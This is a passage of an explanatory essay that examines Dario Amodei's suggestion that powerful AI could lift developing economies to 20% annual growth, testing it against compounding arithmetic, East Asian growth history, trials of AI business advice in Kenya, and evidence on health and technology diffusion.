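# Dario Amodei's claim that AI could bring 20% annual growth to developing countries

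## What Amodei claimed and what 20% a year would mean

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what the world could gain from advanced AI if people avoid its dangers. Much of the essay concerns medicine, mental health, government and work, but one section deals with poor countries. There he suggested that AI might let the economies of the developing world grow by 20% a year. The closest precedent he offered was the growth of roughly 10% a year that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century.

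Amodei's essay is about the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can also do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials, directing experiments or giving people instructions. It works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei left aside the question of when it would arrive, though he thought it could be as early as 2026.

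Amodei uses an idea from economics to judge how much a country of geniuses would change. Extra intelligence adds little to a task when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He calls the gain that more intelligence brings to a task the returns to intelligence, and he lists what limits it. Cells grow at their own speed however clever the biologist is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vast increase in computing power would extend forecasts only slightly. Human laws, habits and governments change slowly, and the laws of physics are fixed. Amodei expects that intelligence will in time make it possible to work around many of these limits, for example through new experiments that no longer need live animals, so he asks how fast that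 could happen in each field.

Amodei predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. He was less sure about economies, because they are so complex and so much in them depends on human consent. He doubted that an AI could plan a whole economy, or that governments should let one try, and he warned that any AI-made development plan would have to cope with corruption and weak institutions. He also called himself only an "informed amateur" in economic development, whereas he has worked professionally in biology and neuroscience.

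Amodei called 20% annual growth in developing countries a "dream scenario" and perhaps "a goal to aim for". Ten percentage points would come from economic decisions made with AI's help, and ten from the spread of technologies that AI helps develop faster. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level. He cautioned that it was "not what happens by default", and ended the section "hopeful, though not confident" about growth of this kind.

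### Would Africa reach China's level?

An economy growing 20% a year is 2.49 times its original size after five years (1.2⁵) and 6.19 times after ten (1.2¹⁰). Amodei put output per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. If output per head in sub-Saharan Africa grew 20% a year, it would reach about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten.

China's output per head was $13,862 in 2025, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for China*. At 20% growth a year, Africa would reach that level in about ten and a half years, close to the upper end of Amodei's range. Reaching it in five years, the lower end, would take growth of about 47% a year.

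The dream depends heavily on getting both sources of growth at once. With only one, output would grow 10% a year, which would multiply it by 2.59 in a decade and take Africa to about $5,200. Adding the other ten percentage points of annual growth would more than double that result.

These calculations treat the 20% as growth per head, but Amodei wrote of GDP growth, which ordinarily means growth in a country's total output, and Africa's population is rising quickly. In its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts that sub-Saharan Africa's total output will grow 4.3% in 2026 and its output per head 1.8%. The difference of 2.5 percentage points is roughly population growth. If total output grew 20% a year and population 2.5%, output per head would grow about 17% a year and reach $9,700 after ten years. It would take a little more than twelve years to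 reach China's present level. That misses the target, but by a fairly small margin for a self-described amateur's guess.

### Would the rest pass the United States?

Amodei's claim about the US level is harder to meet. To pass $75,000 in ten years at 20%, a country has to start at $75,000 divided by 6.19, or about $12,100 per head. At market exchange rates, China is just above that level and India is far below it. Statistics Times (2026) gives an IMF estimate of $2,818 per head for India in 2025, which ten years at 20% would raise to about $17,400. That is more than China's current figure but less than a quarter of the present US figure.

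Market exchange rates, however, make poor countries look poorer than they are, because a meal or a haircut costs less there. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by converting incomes into international dollars, each of which buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States (Our World in Data, 2026). The American figure therefore stays at $75,000, while the Indian figure rises more than fourfold. The IMF puts India at 12,101 international dollars for the year to March 2026, according to CEIC's *India Forecast*. Multiplying this by 6.19 gives about 74,900, almost exactly the American figure. The World Bank's 2024 figure of 11,160, which appears in NationStat's *Inde PIB par habitant, ($ PPA internationaux courants)*, gives 69,100, which falls short.

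| Starting point | Output per head now | After 5 years at 20% | After 10 years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, market rates | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| India, market rates | $2,818 | $7,000 | $17,400 |
| China, market rates | $13,862 | $34,500 | $85,800 |
| India, PPP | 12,101 | 30,100 | 74,900 |
| China, PPP | 29,191 | 72,600 | 180,700 |

Brazil, roughly twice as rich as India at PPP, would pass the American figure after between six and seven years. A country with a quarter of India's income, about 3,000 international dollars, would reach about 18,700 after ten years, well below the 29,191 that Statistics Times reports for China in 2025. No country in the table would pass $75,000 within five years, although China would come close at PPP.

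Amodei's $75,000 is a little low, since US output per head in current dollars was already above $80,000 when he wrote. Every extra $10,000 adds about $1,600 to the output per head a country must start with to reach the US level after a decade of 20% growth, so using the higher figure would put India back below that threshold. But prices and wages in a fast-growing poor country usually rise towards those of rich countries (the Balassa-Samuelson effect), so its output measured at market exchange rates tends to grow faster than its real output. The market-rate rows therefore probably understate what a decade of 20% growth would do.

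Middle-income countries would pass the United States within the decade, while the poorest would not on either measure. India is a borderline case, and whether "much of" the developing world would pass the United States depends largely on it.

### Growing fast and catching up

Passing today's American income is also easier than catching up with Americans, whose income will keep growing. Output per head is $75,000 in the United States, 37.5 times Africa's $2,000. If African output per head grows 20% a year and American output per head 2%, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.2/1.02 each year, and the two meet after about 22 years. If AI also speeds up American growth, to 10% a year, catching up takes about 42 years.

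After ten years in that faster-growth scenario, Africans would have $12,400 per person and Americans about $194,500. Africa would have risen from a thirty-seventh of the American level to about a sixteenth, but the dollar gap would have grown from $73,000 to $182,000. Even if the United States grew at only 2%, the gap would be slightly wider after a decade.

Amodei hoped that developing countries would overtake where rich countries are now, but he wrote that those behind "won't fully catch up, at least not in the first few years". Readers of the essay disagree about how much that matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued in *AI #86* that how people live matters, not how they compare with others. In his example, someone with two cows still has two cows when a neighbour buys more. *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026) treats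 a widening gap as a serious loss, because people in the countries left behind would go hungry and die earlier than they need to. Like Mowshowitz, Proenca is concerned with absolute living conditions, and if Africa really did grow at 20%, much of that hardship would disappear, however rich Americans became. But Proenca fears that AI will speed up growth in rich countries and leave poor ones growing near their present pace.

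That present pace is slow. The IMF estimated in April 2026 that emerging and developing economies grew 4.4% in 2025, and it forecast 3.9% for 2026 and 4.2% for 2027. The figures for sub-Saharan Africa were 4.5%, 4.3% and 4.4%. Newer forecasts differ only a little. In October, the IMF was reported to expect growth of 4.5% for Africa in 2026 and 5% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war*). The World Bank's October forecast for sub-Saharan Africa was 4.3% for 2026, which the Bank warned was too slow to cut extreme poverty substantially or create enough jobs for a fast-growing workforce (allAfrica, 2026, *Liberia*).

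Growth per head is slower. At 1.8% a year, sub-Saharan Africa would need about 102 years for the sixfold rise that 20% growth would produce in ten. Amodei's scenario would therefore require African economies to make about a century's progress in a decade, as he predicted for biology, even though he thought intelligence had less to offer economic growth.

### A forecast or a hope?

Soon after the essay appeared, readers began to argue about what kind of claim the 20% figure was. Amodei had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he expected a minority to find his predictions "pretty tame" and said they should get outside more. He added that tameness was good for society, because he thought the pace he described was close to the limit of what people could absorb "without extreme turbulence".

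Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, objected. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, Barnett said writers should state what is likely to happen rather than tell a story because it is good for society. He singled out the growth figures as tame, meaning "likely inaccurate" if Amodei intended them as predictions. He pointed out that the footnote is attached to a sentence in which Amodei calls his statements predictions, and that an essay describing only what its author wanted would be misleading. He did not accuse Amodei of dishonesty. Kurt Ographien, another commentator, replied that the essay is "explicitly normative, not predictive", that it describes a good future, and that Amodei thinks a good future is a tame one.

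Mowshowitz mostly sided with Barnett. He thought a writer could reasonably describe how fast things could go before more speed made them worse, as long as the writer was clear about doing so. Mowshowitz thought Amodei was not clear and seemed to be predicting how fast AI could change things.

Mowshowitz is right about the essay as a whole. Amodei says that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and he introduces the list containing the growth paragraph as guesses about how things may go. Ographien has the stronger case about the 20% figure, since Amodei calls it a dream twice within a few lines. But Barnett's objection still applies to a dream. If a dream is the best outcome one can seriously hope for, then a person who expects faster growth will find this one too small. Some researchers take much faster growth seriously. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson,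 2021) examines how likely the whole world economy is to grow more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Growth of 20% in the poorer countries alone is moderate by comparison. An economy growing at 30% doubles in about two years and eight months, while one growing at 20% takes three years and ten months.

Others thought Amodei too optimistic about speed in general. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, agreed with much of the essay but expected human failings and existing institutions to slow progress more than Amodei did. The writer T. Greer doubted that new technology would turn into economic gains within five to ten years. Amodei conceded part of their point by using the word "dream", since he never said that institutions would stop slowing progress on their own, but the word doesn't refute either objection.

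Mowshowitz also objected that all the numbers depend on Amodei's assumption that AI will be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. Amodei does not explain how anyone would achieve this. He also assumes that AI becomes powerful and then stays at about that level for five years or more, while the economy otherwise carries on much as before. Mowshowitz said he would find that "very surprising".

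The 20% figure assumes a fairly narrow scenario in which AI is strong enough to remake poor economies but leaves finance ministries, markets and national accounts standing. If people lose control of AI, a forecast of African GDP no longer matters. If AI keeps improving well past Amodei's definition, 20% may be far too low, or GDP may stop being a useful measure of how people are doing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in 2026, Amodei similarly described the earlier essay as a dream of a civilization in which "the risks had been addressed".

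### The number in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject on 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Business Today (2026) quotes him wondering whether AI could take rich countries into the "10% growth range". He said India still had a great deal of catch-up growth to come, which is the fast growth a poorer country can achieve by adopting what richer ones already use. India was one of the few places where he wondered if there could be "20 or 25% growth", though he said this sounded absurd. In PTI's fuller account, *AI benefits for Global South and India can be huge* (2026), his reasons are that India has technical talent, is eager to adopt AI, and already has the basic ingredients of growth for AI to bring together.

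The top of Amodei's range had risen from 20% in the 2024 essay to 25% in Delhi, but the claim now covered fewer countries. The essay described 20% growth as a dream for the whole developing world, whereas in Delhi he raised it as a possibility for India and a few other places, and listed strengths that many poorer countries lack. The higher figure should not count for much, because wondering aloud on a stage is a weaker commitment than writing a number down.

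In the same catch-up calculation, if the United States grew 10% a year from $75,000 per person and India started from 12,101 international dollars, India would catch up in about 21 years at 20% growth or 14 years at 25%, the two rates Amodei gave in Delhi. The extra five points shorten the time by about a third because they raise the difference between the two countries' growth rates from 10 points to 15.

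In June 2026 Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which is mainly about US policy. In its section on macroeconomics, he expects "extremely rapid and robust" growth from powerful AI but gives no rate. His concern there has shifted from producing growth to sharing it, and he fears that economies could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". Anthropic's later projections are also for the United States, the country that poorer ones are supposed to be catching up with. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes a company report with three paths for the US economy to 2030. In October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok about an internal projection of US output approaching $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform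 US Economy by 2030* (2026).

Amodei's forecast runs from the arrival of powerful AI, and by late 2026 AI meets a good part of his definition. It proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and can work unattended on jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But its abilities are still uneven, and the definition requires better-than-Nobel performance across most fields together with the independence of a good employee. Amodei did not think AI had met the definition in June, when he wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer".

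On that estimate, powerful AI arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and his five to ten years end between 2032 and 2038. African growth of 4% in 2026 is therefore no evidence against him. The rapid progress of AI since 2024 doesn't show that the growth will follow, either. Even slow growth in 2035 would not strictly prove him wrong, because he said that the dream would not come true by default. People can already check whether better economic decisions and faster-spreading technology have ever each added anything like ten percentage points to annual growth, and what stood in the way where they did not.

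## Could AI-advised governments add ten points of growth?

Amodei's case for the first ten points rests on East Asia's precedent of roughly 10% annual growth, which he credits to human planners. He writes that they pulled "a few key levers" rather than running whole economies. The two he names are export-led growth, which meant steering investment towards firms that could sell abroad, and resisting the temptation to live off natural resources. He thinks choosing such levers well has high returns to intelligence, even though people and institutions get in the way. AI should therefore choose better than ministers do now, and "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could plausibly match or exceed East Asia's 10%.

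AI advice could add ten points of growth only if these policies caused the past growth, and if governments that don't use them today hold back mainly because they don't know better. Economists dispute both assumptions.

### Advising and planning

Amodei's AI finance minister would advise a human one, because he doesn't want governments to hand their economic policy to an AI. The adviser could help only if the government were willing to listen. Amodei expects some governments to be enthusiastic and others skeptical, and he leaves open how to persuade the skeptics without overriding a country's right to govern itself. He also describes corruption as a trap, since it keeps people poor and poverty leads to more corruption. He suggests that AI might find ways around such obstacles, but his clearest examples come from health, such as releasing modified mosquitoes to control malaria without treating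 millions of people individually. Growth policy has few such shortcuts. A bank reform, for example, works only if bankers, judges and tax officials cooperate.

Amodei's doubt that an AI could plan a whole economy comes from an argument known as the socialist calculation problem. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which abolishes markets for land, machines and materials also abolishes their prices. Its planners then cannot tell whether a ton of steel is worth more in a bridge or in tractors. Friedrich Hayek later added that much of the knowledge a planner needs is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper may never write down what sold this week, but the shopkeeper's orders still affect prices, which other people respond to. On Hayek's view, a cleverer planner gains little because the information never reaches the planner. Amodei suspects that an economy resembles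 a chaotic system, whose complexity people have to manage mostly in a decentralized way.

In a footnote he relays the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that large companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to centralize enough data to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could, which may force economists to revise Hayek's argument. But these companies are still very different from a planned economy. Uber can set fares centrally because cars and fuel already have market prices, and a company that misjudges its customers loses them to a rival.

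Amodei's proposal doesn't depend on who wins this argument, though, because adjusting a few policies leaves prices in place. South Korea's planners even used foreign markets to check their own choices. They gave cheap credit to firms that met export targets, so customers abroad helped decide which firms got it.

### How fast East Asia grew

Amodei's 10% is slightly generous. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, list the episodes up to 2010 in which a country's output per head grew more than 6% a year for at least eight years. There are only 28, and these are the East Asian leaders among them:

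| Economy | Period | Yearly growth per head | In the following period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | still growing fast in 2010 |

Populations in these economies grew by about 1 or 2% a year, so total output grew by roughly 8 to 10%. Only three countries on the list had episodes of growth above 9% per head: Trinidad and Tobago, Gabon and Angola, which all export oil or gas.

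Werker (2012), in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, looked at total output instead, using World Bank data for 1960 to 2010 that leave out Taiwan. He found 33 episodes in which a country's growth averaged at least 10% a year for eight years or more. Singapore had one from 1962 to 1975, and China had one from 1977 to 2010. South Korea, perhaps the best-known success of export-led planning, had none. Among the famous success stories, only China kept up double-digit growth throughout its rise.

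Sustained growth of even 7% a year is rare. In 2008 the Growth Commission, a panel led by the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, identified only thirteen economies that had averaged at least that for 25 years or longer since the Second World War. Nine are in East or Southeast Asia, and the others are Botswana, Brazil, Malta and Oman. Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008), a critical review of the report, points out that the Commission studied only these thirteen. The comparison therefore leaves out countries that adopted the same policies and stayed poor, which makes it hard to tell which policies work. Amodei's argument has the same gap. He could answer that intelligence separates good industrial policy from bad, but a list of successes can't show that either.

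Fast growth also tends to end abruptly. In Pritchett and Summers's list of 28 episodes, the median episode lasted nine years, and growth per head then fell to a median of 2.1%, close to the world average. Only two episodes, one in South Korea and one in China, gave way to even faster growth. But Amodei's scenario covers only five to ten years, so a nine-year episode would be nearly long enough.

Starting a burst is harder, and the evidence on it is worse for Amodei. Pritchett and Summers cite earlier work by Pritchett, Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik, which found that sudden accelerations in growth are fairly common but that neither good policy nor policy reform explains their timing well. Pritchett and Summers add that nearly every cause of growth proposed in one study has failed to hold up in some later study. Growth economics begins to look like particle physics, Amodei's own example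 of a field short of data rather than theories. Their data covered 142 countries and six decades at most. An AI could get more out of those records than economists have, and it could add tax files or satellite images, but it couldn't test how a country would have grown in the 1960s under a different trade policy.

The evidence is better on avoiding disasters. In a 2013 study cited by Pritchett and Summers, McDermott and Breuer argue that bad policies explain the start of depressions better than good policies explain the start of booms. Brazil's output per head grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. If an adviser had kept it growing at even 2% a year, Brazilians would have been about 55% richer by 2002, an enormous benefit but far less than ten extra points of growth a year would bring.

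### Why it grew

Economists disagree about what the planners contributed to East Asia's growth. Alice Amsden and Robert Wade, who studied South Korea and Taiwan, credited the governments, which picked industries to support and made that support depend on results. In its 1993 report *The East Asian Miracle*, the World Bank gave more weight to basics such as schooling, high saving and low inflation, and doubted that favoring particular industries had usually helped. Alwyn Young and Paul Krugman argued in the 1990s that most of the growth in the smaller East Asian economies came from putting more people to work, educating them and investing heavily, rather than from unusual gains in efficiency.

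If Young and Krugman are right, an AI finance minister would be limited by how much the country can invest, which has little to do with intelligence. Werker's double-digit growers began with investment at about 22% of output, and the share rose by 0.7 percentage points a year, nearly three times as fast as in countries growing 6 or 7%. Households in the faster group consumed 54% of output, compared with 60% in the slower one. China invested around 40% of its output when it grew 10% a year in the 2000s. An AI could recommend investing this much, but people in the country would have to consume less or foreigners would have to lend the money.

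The record on natural resources is mixed too. Resource exports contributed to 17 of Werker's 33 episodes, so countries can grow fast without avoiding them. Part of this is accounting, since pumping more oil raises GDP by the oil's market value. Amodei's advice looks better once the boom ends. Gabon's output per head grew 9.3% a year from 1968 to 1976 and then shrank by 2.7% a year.

Amodei counts the spread of technology separately from better decisions, as the second ten points of growth, but East Asian firms grew partly by adopting foreign machines and methods. If some of East Asia's 10% growth came from technology, the precedent supports fewer than ten points for decisions alone. Good decisions were probably what let the technology in, but in that case the two halves of the 20% overlap and can't simply be added together.

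### Ignorance or self-interest?

Suppose these policies work, and latecomers can still grow through exports despite automation. Many governments have known about the policies for decades. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers often choose bad policies because those policies keep them in power or make them rich. They reject the idea that poor countries are poor because their leaders don't know which policies would help. In Ghana, one of their cases, Prime Minister Kofi Busia sharply devalued the currency in December 1971, as the IMF had urged. The army overthrew him within three weeks, and the new regime reversed much of the devaluation.

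Werker's count supports this. Only four of the 17 episodes backed by resource money included serious reforms. He concludes that governments find it hard to reform while they are receiving a lot of unearned income. He wrote his study for Liberia's government after the president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked for a briefing on how other countries had achieved double-digit growth. He judged that Liberia could do it with continued aid, foreign investment and a rapid increase in mining. Two years later, Ebola and falling iron-ore prices brought the country's growth almost to a halt. An AI adviser might have planned better for a fall in ore prices, but bad luck can slow growth even when a president wants advice and gets good advice.

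Tyler Cowen objects more broadly that people and institutions would slow progress more than Amodei expects (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). He explained why in *Tyler Cowen*, an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same year. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, he said, although "the intelligence required for that is not scarce". Amodei's argument about the returns to intelligence also accepts that other factors limit progress, so the two differ over how much those factors limit it. Cowen, talking mainly about the United States, expected AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth, a twentieth of what Amodei hopes developing countries will gain from better decisions alone.

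The water example is weaker than it sounds. The world has plenty of hydraulic engineers, but a rural district in Chad may have none, and nobody to check contractors' invoices. Cheap AI could provide some of that expertise locally. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei suggests using AI to help governments deliver services, which could do more for growth than advice on tariffs. But AI would help less where officials don't want the invoices checked.

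The example that best supports Amodei is China, which grew about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power. Patel asked Cowen where the bottlenecks were then. Cowen replied that China had started from about $200 per head and has since struggled to pull ahead of Mexico. This doesn't really answer Patel, because many countries were as poor as China in the 1970s and stayed poor. China shows that a change of policy can quickly raise an economy's growth without any change in its people. But the change came after Mao's death, when new leaders wanted something different, and an adviser can't put such leaders in power.

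According to Mowshowitz, T. Greer doubts the five-to-ten-year timetable because the physical world changes slowly. Export-led growth needs ports, power stations and trained workers. Mowshowitz answers that most people who make this objection don't appreciate what powerful AI means. They treat it as a list of new gadgets whose benefits can be added up, which he calls "intelligence denialism". He has a point, since millions of tireless experts could design, finance and supervise many ports at once, though they would still need land, concrete and permits. Mowshowitz also concedes that under Amodei's own assumptions, where AI stays only barely powerful and the usual constraints still bind, people might act against their own interests "a lot more than Dario suggests".

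Mowshowitz relays comments on the essay from the economist Matt Clancy, who observed that opinions on questions like this one often fail to converge even after people have shared their information. He thinks people judge by what feels reasonable, and their gut reactions differ. He added that a country of geniuses in a datacenter would be so strange that "it's hard to know whose intuitions to trust". Mowshowitz replied that intuitions drawn from the past deserve no trust here.

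Clancy had already debated this with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. The skeptical case in that debate is that US growth stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, even as electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed life. Besiroglu answered that AI able to replace human labor could raise growth very substantially, at least for a while. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey traces the divide to "weak links", the slow steps in production that hold back everything else. Economists treat them as serious limits on growth, but Coey doubts that their models will persuade AI optimists, because a growth economist would have recognized every part of those models ten years ago. The American record is a poor guide for developing countries anyway, since catch-up growth has often run far above 2%. But if the past is no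 guide to powerful AI, as Mowshowitz's rule implies, Amodei can't rely on the East Asian precedent either.

### What happens when people get AI advice

Researchers have begun to test AI advice on small businesses in poor countries. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ran from about $15 near the bottom of the group to $340 near the top. Some owners, chosen at random, received an adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide, so that any difference between the groups would come from the AI rather than from receiving help. According to MIT Sloan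 Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before the trial, which ran from May to November 2023.

On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary between firms), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the AI. Those above the median did about 15% better, although the evidence for that gain is weak.

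In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the split between stronger and weaker owners arose because the weaker ones had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, since neither their questions nor the advice seemed to explain it. If governments behave the same way, AI advice would help well-run ministries most and might harm those that most need help.

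GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might give struggling business owners fewer bad suggestions to choose from. Newer trials are under way. Anderson's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026) registers an experiment in Kampala in which half the entrepreneurs get an AI tool for understanding customers and building demand. The June registration includes no results.

Even the positive half of the Kenyan result, a one-time gain of 15%, is small beside Amodei's ten points. Spread over a decade, it comes to about 1.4 points of growth a year. To produce ten points a year, advice would have to deliver another such gain roughly every eighteen months. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of nearby competitors, in which case Kenya as a whole gained less.

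Good advice could be worth far more to a finance ministry than to a car wash, because one sound decision about the exchange rate affects every firm in the country. A ministry also has staff who can study a proposal before anyone acts on it. But the trial was an easy test in one respect, because the Kenyan owners kept whatever they earned by following good advice, while a minister who follows it may lose an ally or an election.

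Even so, governments have started to experiment. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public tenders to keep them free of corruption. Running tenders is a narrower job than choosing a growth strategy, and it will be hard to tell how Diella affects Albania's growth, because no one can observe how the economy would have grown without it. Any test of AI finance ministers would have the same problem, since there are fewer than two hundred national finance ministries and researchers can't assign their advisers at random.

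## Could the spread of new technology add another ten points?

Amodei expects the other ten points to come from poor countries adopting inventions that AI speeds up. Some of these inventions are medical. He writes that ridding a country of AIDS, malaria and parasitic worms would have a "transformative effect on productivity", and that treatments for mood and concentration would help workers everywhere. The rest include energy technology, transport drones, building materials and better logistics, which he thinks "may simply permeate the world naturally". His example is mobile phones, which spread across sub-Saharan Africa because people bought them, without help from charities.

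### Health and income

In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) studied how health affects growth, using one of the largest health improvements poor countries have had. From the 1940s, penicillin, DDT and new vaccines sharply cut deaths from infectious disease. The countries where those diseases had killed the most people stood to gain the most, whatever their economic policies. Acemoglu and Johnson used earlier death rates and the dates of the new treatments to predict how much life expectancy would rise in each country, and looked at what happened to its economy. Each 1% rise in life expectancy raised population by 1.7 to 2% but had a much smaller effect on total output. They found no evidence that income per head rose.

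On those estimates, a country whose life expectancy rose from 50 to 60 years would end up with 36 to 44% more people. It would have no more farmland, and it would need decades to build enough roads, schools and machines for everyone.

Critics argued that the test was unfair because countries that were already healthy in 1940 had the least room to improve and grew faster afterwards, perhaps thanks to their good health. Acemoglu and Johnson (2014), in a reply also titled *Disease and Development*, allowed for this and still found no positive effect on income per head.

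Studies of individuals are much more favorable to Amodei's claim. Researchers in western Kenya followed schoolchildren for twenty years after a deworming program, and those who had received two or three extra years of treatment earned 13% more per hour as adults. Bleakley (2008) noted in *When Does Improving Health Raise GDP?* that estimates of health's effect on output range from extremely positive to substantially negative. Bleakley's own work compared people born before and after malaria campaigns in the United States and Latin America, and found that earnings rose more between the two generations in places that had a lot of malaria beforehand than in places that had little.

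Both sets of findings can be right. Worms weaken people far more often than they kill them, so deworming helps children grow up stronger without changing the population much. A campaign against deadly diseases also makes people stronger, but it saves millions of lives, so more people share the same land and capital. In 2008 the economists Quamrul Ashraf, Ashley Lester and David Weil simulated both effects together. Income per head rose by much less than policymakers often claimed, and the gain could take three decades or more to appear.

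That delay is a serious problem for a forecast covering five to ten years. A child cured of worms at eight is only eighteen a decade later. Even if every worker eventually earned 13% more, this would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the roughly forty years a workforce takes to turn over. Treating adults works faster. Antiretroviral drugs, for example, returned many people with HIV to work within months.

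The most hopeful estimate for malaria is far higher. Acemoglu and Johnson cite a claim by John Gallup and Jeffrey Sachs that ending the disease could add as much as 2.6 points a year to African growth. But Gallup and Sachs compared countries, and Giving What We Can's *The economic benefits of malaria eradication* points out that simple comparisons of this kind can't separate the effect of disease on income from the effect of poverty on disease. Even if the estimate is right, ending malaria would add about a quarter of the ten points.

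### The mobile phone precedent

Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per hundred people in 2000 and more than seventy by 2015, but the region's economic growth changed much less. Output per head rose by 2 or 3% a year in the 2000s, when high commodity prices also helped, and barely rose in the second half of the 2010s.

Studies have found that phones and internet access raised living standards and employment in parts of India and Africa. When phones reached the fishing towns of Kerala in India, fishermen could call several markets before deciding where to land. Robert Jensen found that this nearly ended the waste of unsold fish, raised fishermen's profits by about 8% and lowered prices for buyers. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that mobile money lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026),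 an IMF paper on AI in sub-Saharan Africa, cites a study which found that new undersea internet cables raised employment by 4 to 10% in the parts of Africa they connected. These findings contradict *The AI Development Fallacy* (Schram, 2024), a blog post attacking Amodei's essay, which concludes that smartphones and mobile internet had "vanishingly little impact" on productivity, growth or living standards and lists only the essay itself as a source.

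Schram would have been right to say that phones never brought growth anywhere near ten points a year. The gains were real, but most happened once and in particular trades. The early results for AI in farming look similar. Schindler and colleagues report that, after one season, farmers who received AI advice by text message had 17% higher yields and 23% higher farm incomes than similar farmers. Farming makes up roughly a fifth of the region's output, so a 23% gain on every farm would raise total output by about 5%, or half of Amodei's ten points for a single year.

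Phones were also unusually easy to adopt, since a customer needed only a handset and a signal. Electricity has spread far more slowly. About 35 million people in sub-Saharan Africa gain access to it each year, but the population grows so fast that the number without it falls by only about 5 million. Some of the new energy technology Amodei describes could be as easy to buy as a phone, as solar panels already are. But a factory that runs day and night needs a grid or a lot of batteries.

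Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, distinguish having a technology from being able to make money with it. Early tractors in Africa often stood idle because farmers lacked fuel, credit or anyone to repair them. Using decades of data, Imam and Temple estimated that a country typically takes 16 years to climb out of the world's bottom group for capital per worker, 32 years for education and skills, and 44 years for productivity, meaning how much it gets out of the workers and machines it has. AI might shorten the 44 years by diagnosing broken tractors or training managers, but countries have usually acquired machines long before they learned to use them well.

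Amodei agrees that adoption takes time. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, he shared a stage with Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the Indian technology company Infosys and had led India's digital identity program. According to Voice&Data, Amodei said that even if AI stopped improving that day, its economic impact could become much greater as companies caught up. Nilekani called diffusion "a different ball game" from building models, because it involves institutions, negotiation and trust. Asked about Amodei's hopes of 20 to 25% growth for India, he said, "if I get 10%, I will be happy". Even 10% would be well above India's recent growth of 6 or 7%.

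In an interview the same month, Amodei said AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He also said he worried more about the developing world than about rich countries, because it lacks functioning markets, and that getting medicines to poor countries "won't happen on its own". This is hard to reconcile with the hope in the essay that technology would spread there naturally through markets.

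### When labor is no longer scarce

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a harder problem than slow adoption. He said poor countries catch up because they have underused labor to which richer countries can bring capital and know-how. If AI and robots can do the work, labor is no longer scarce, and the reason to bring the capital disappears.

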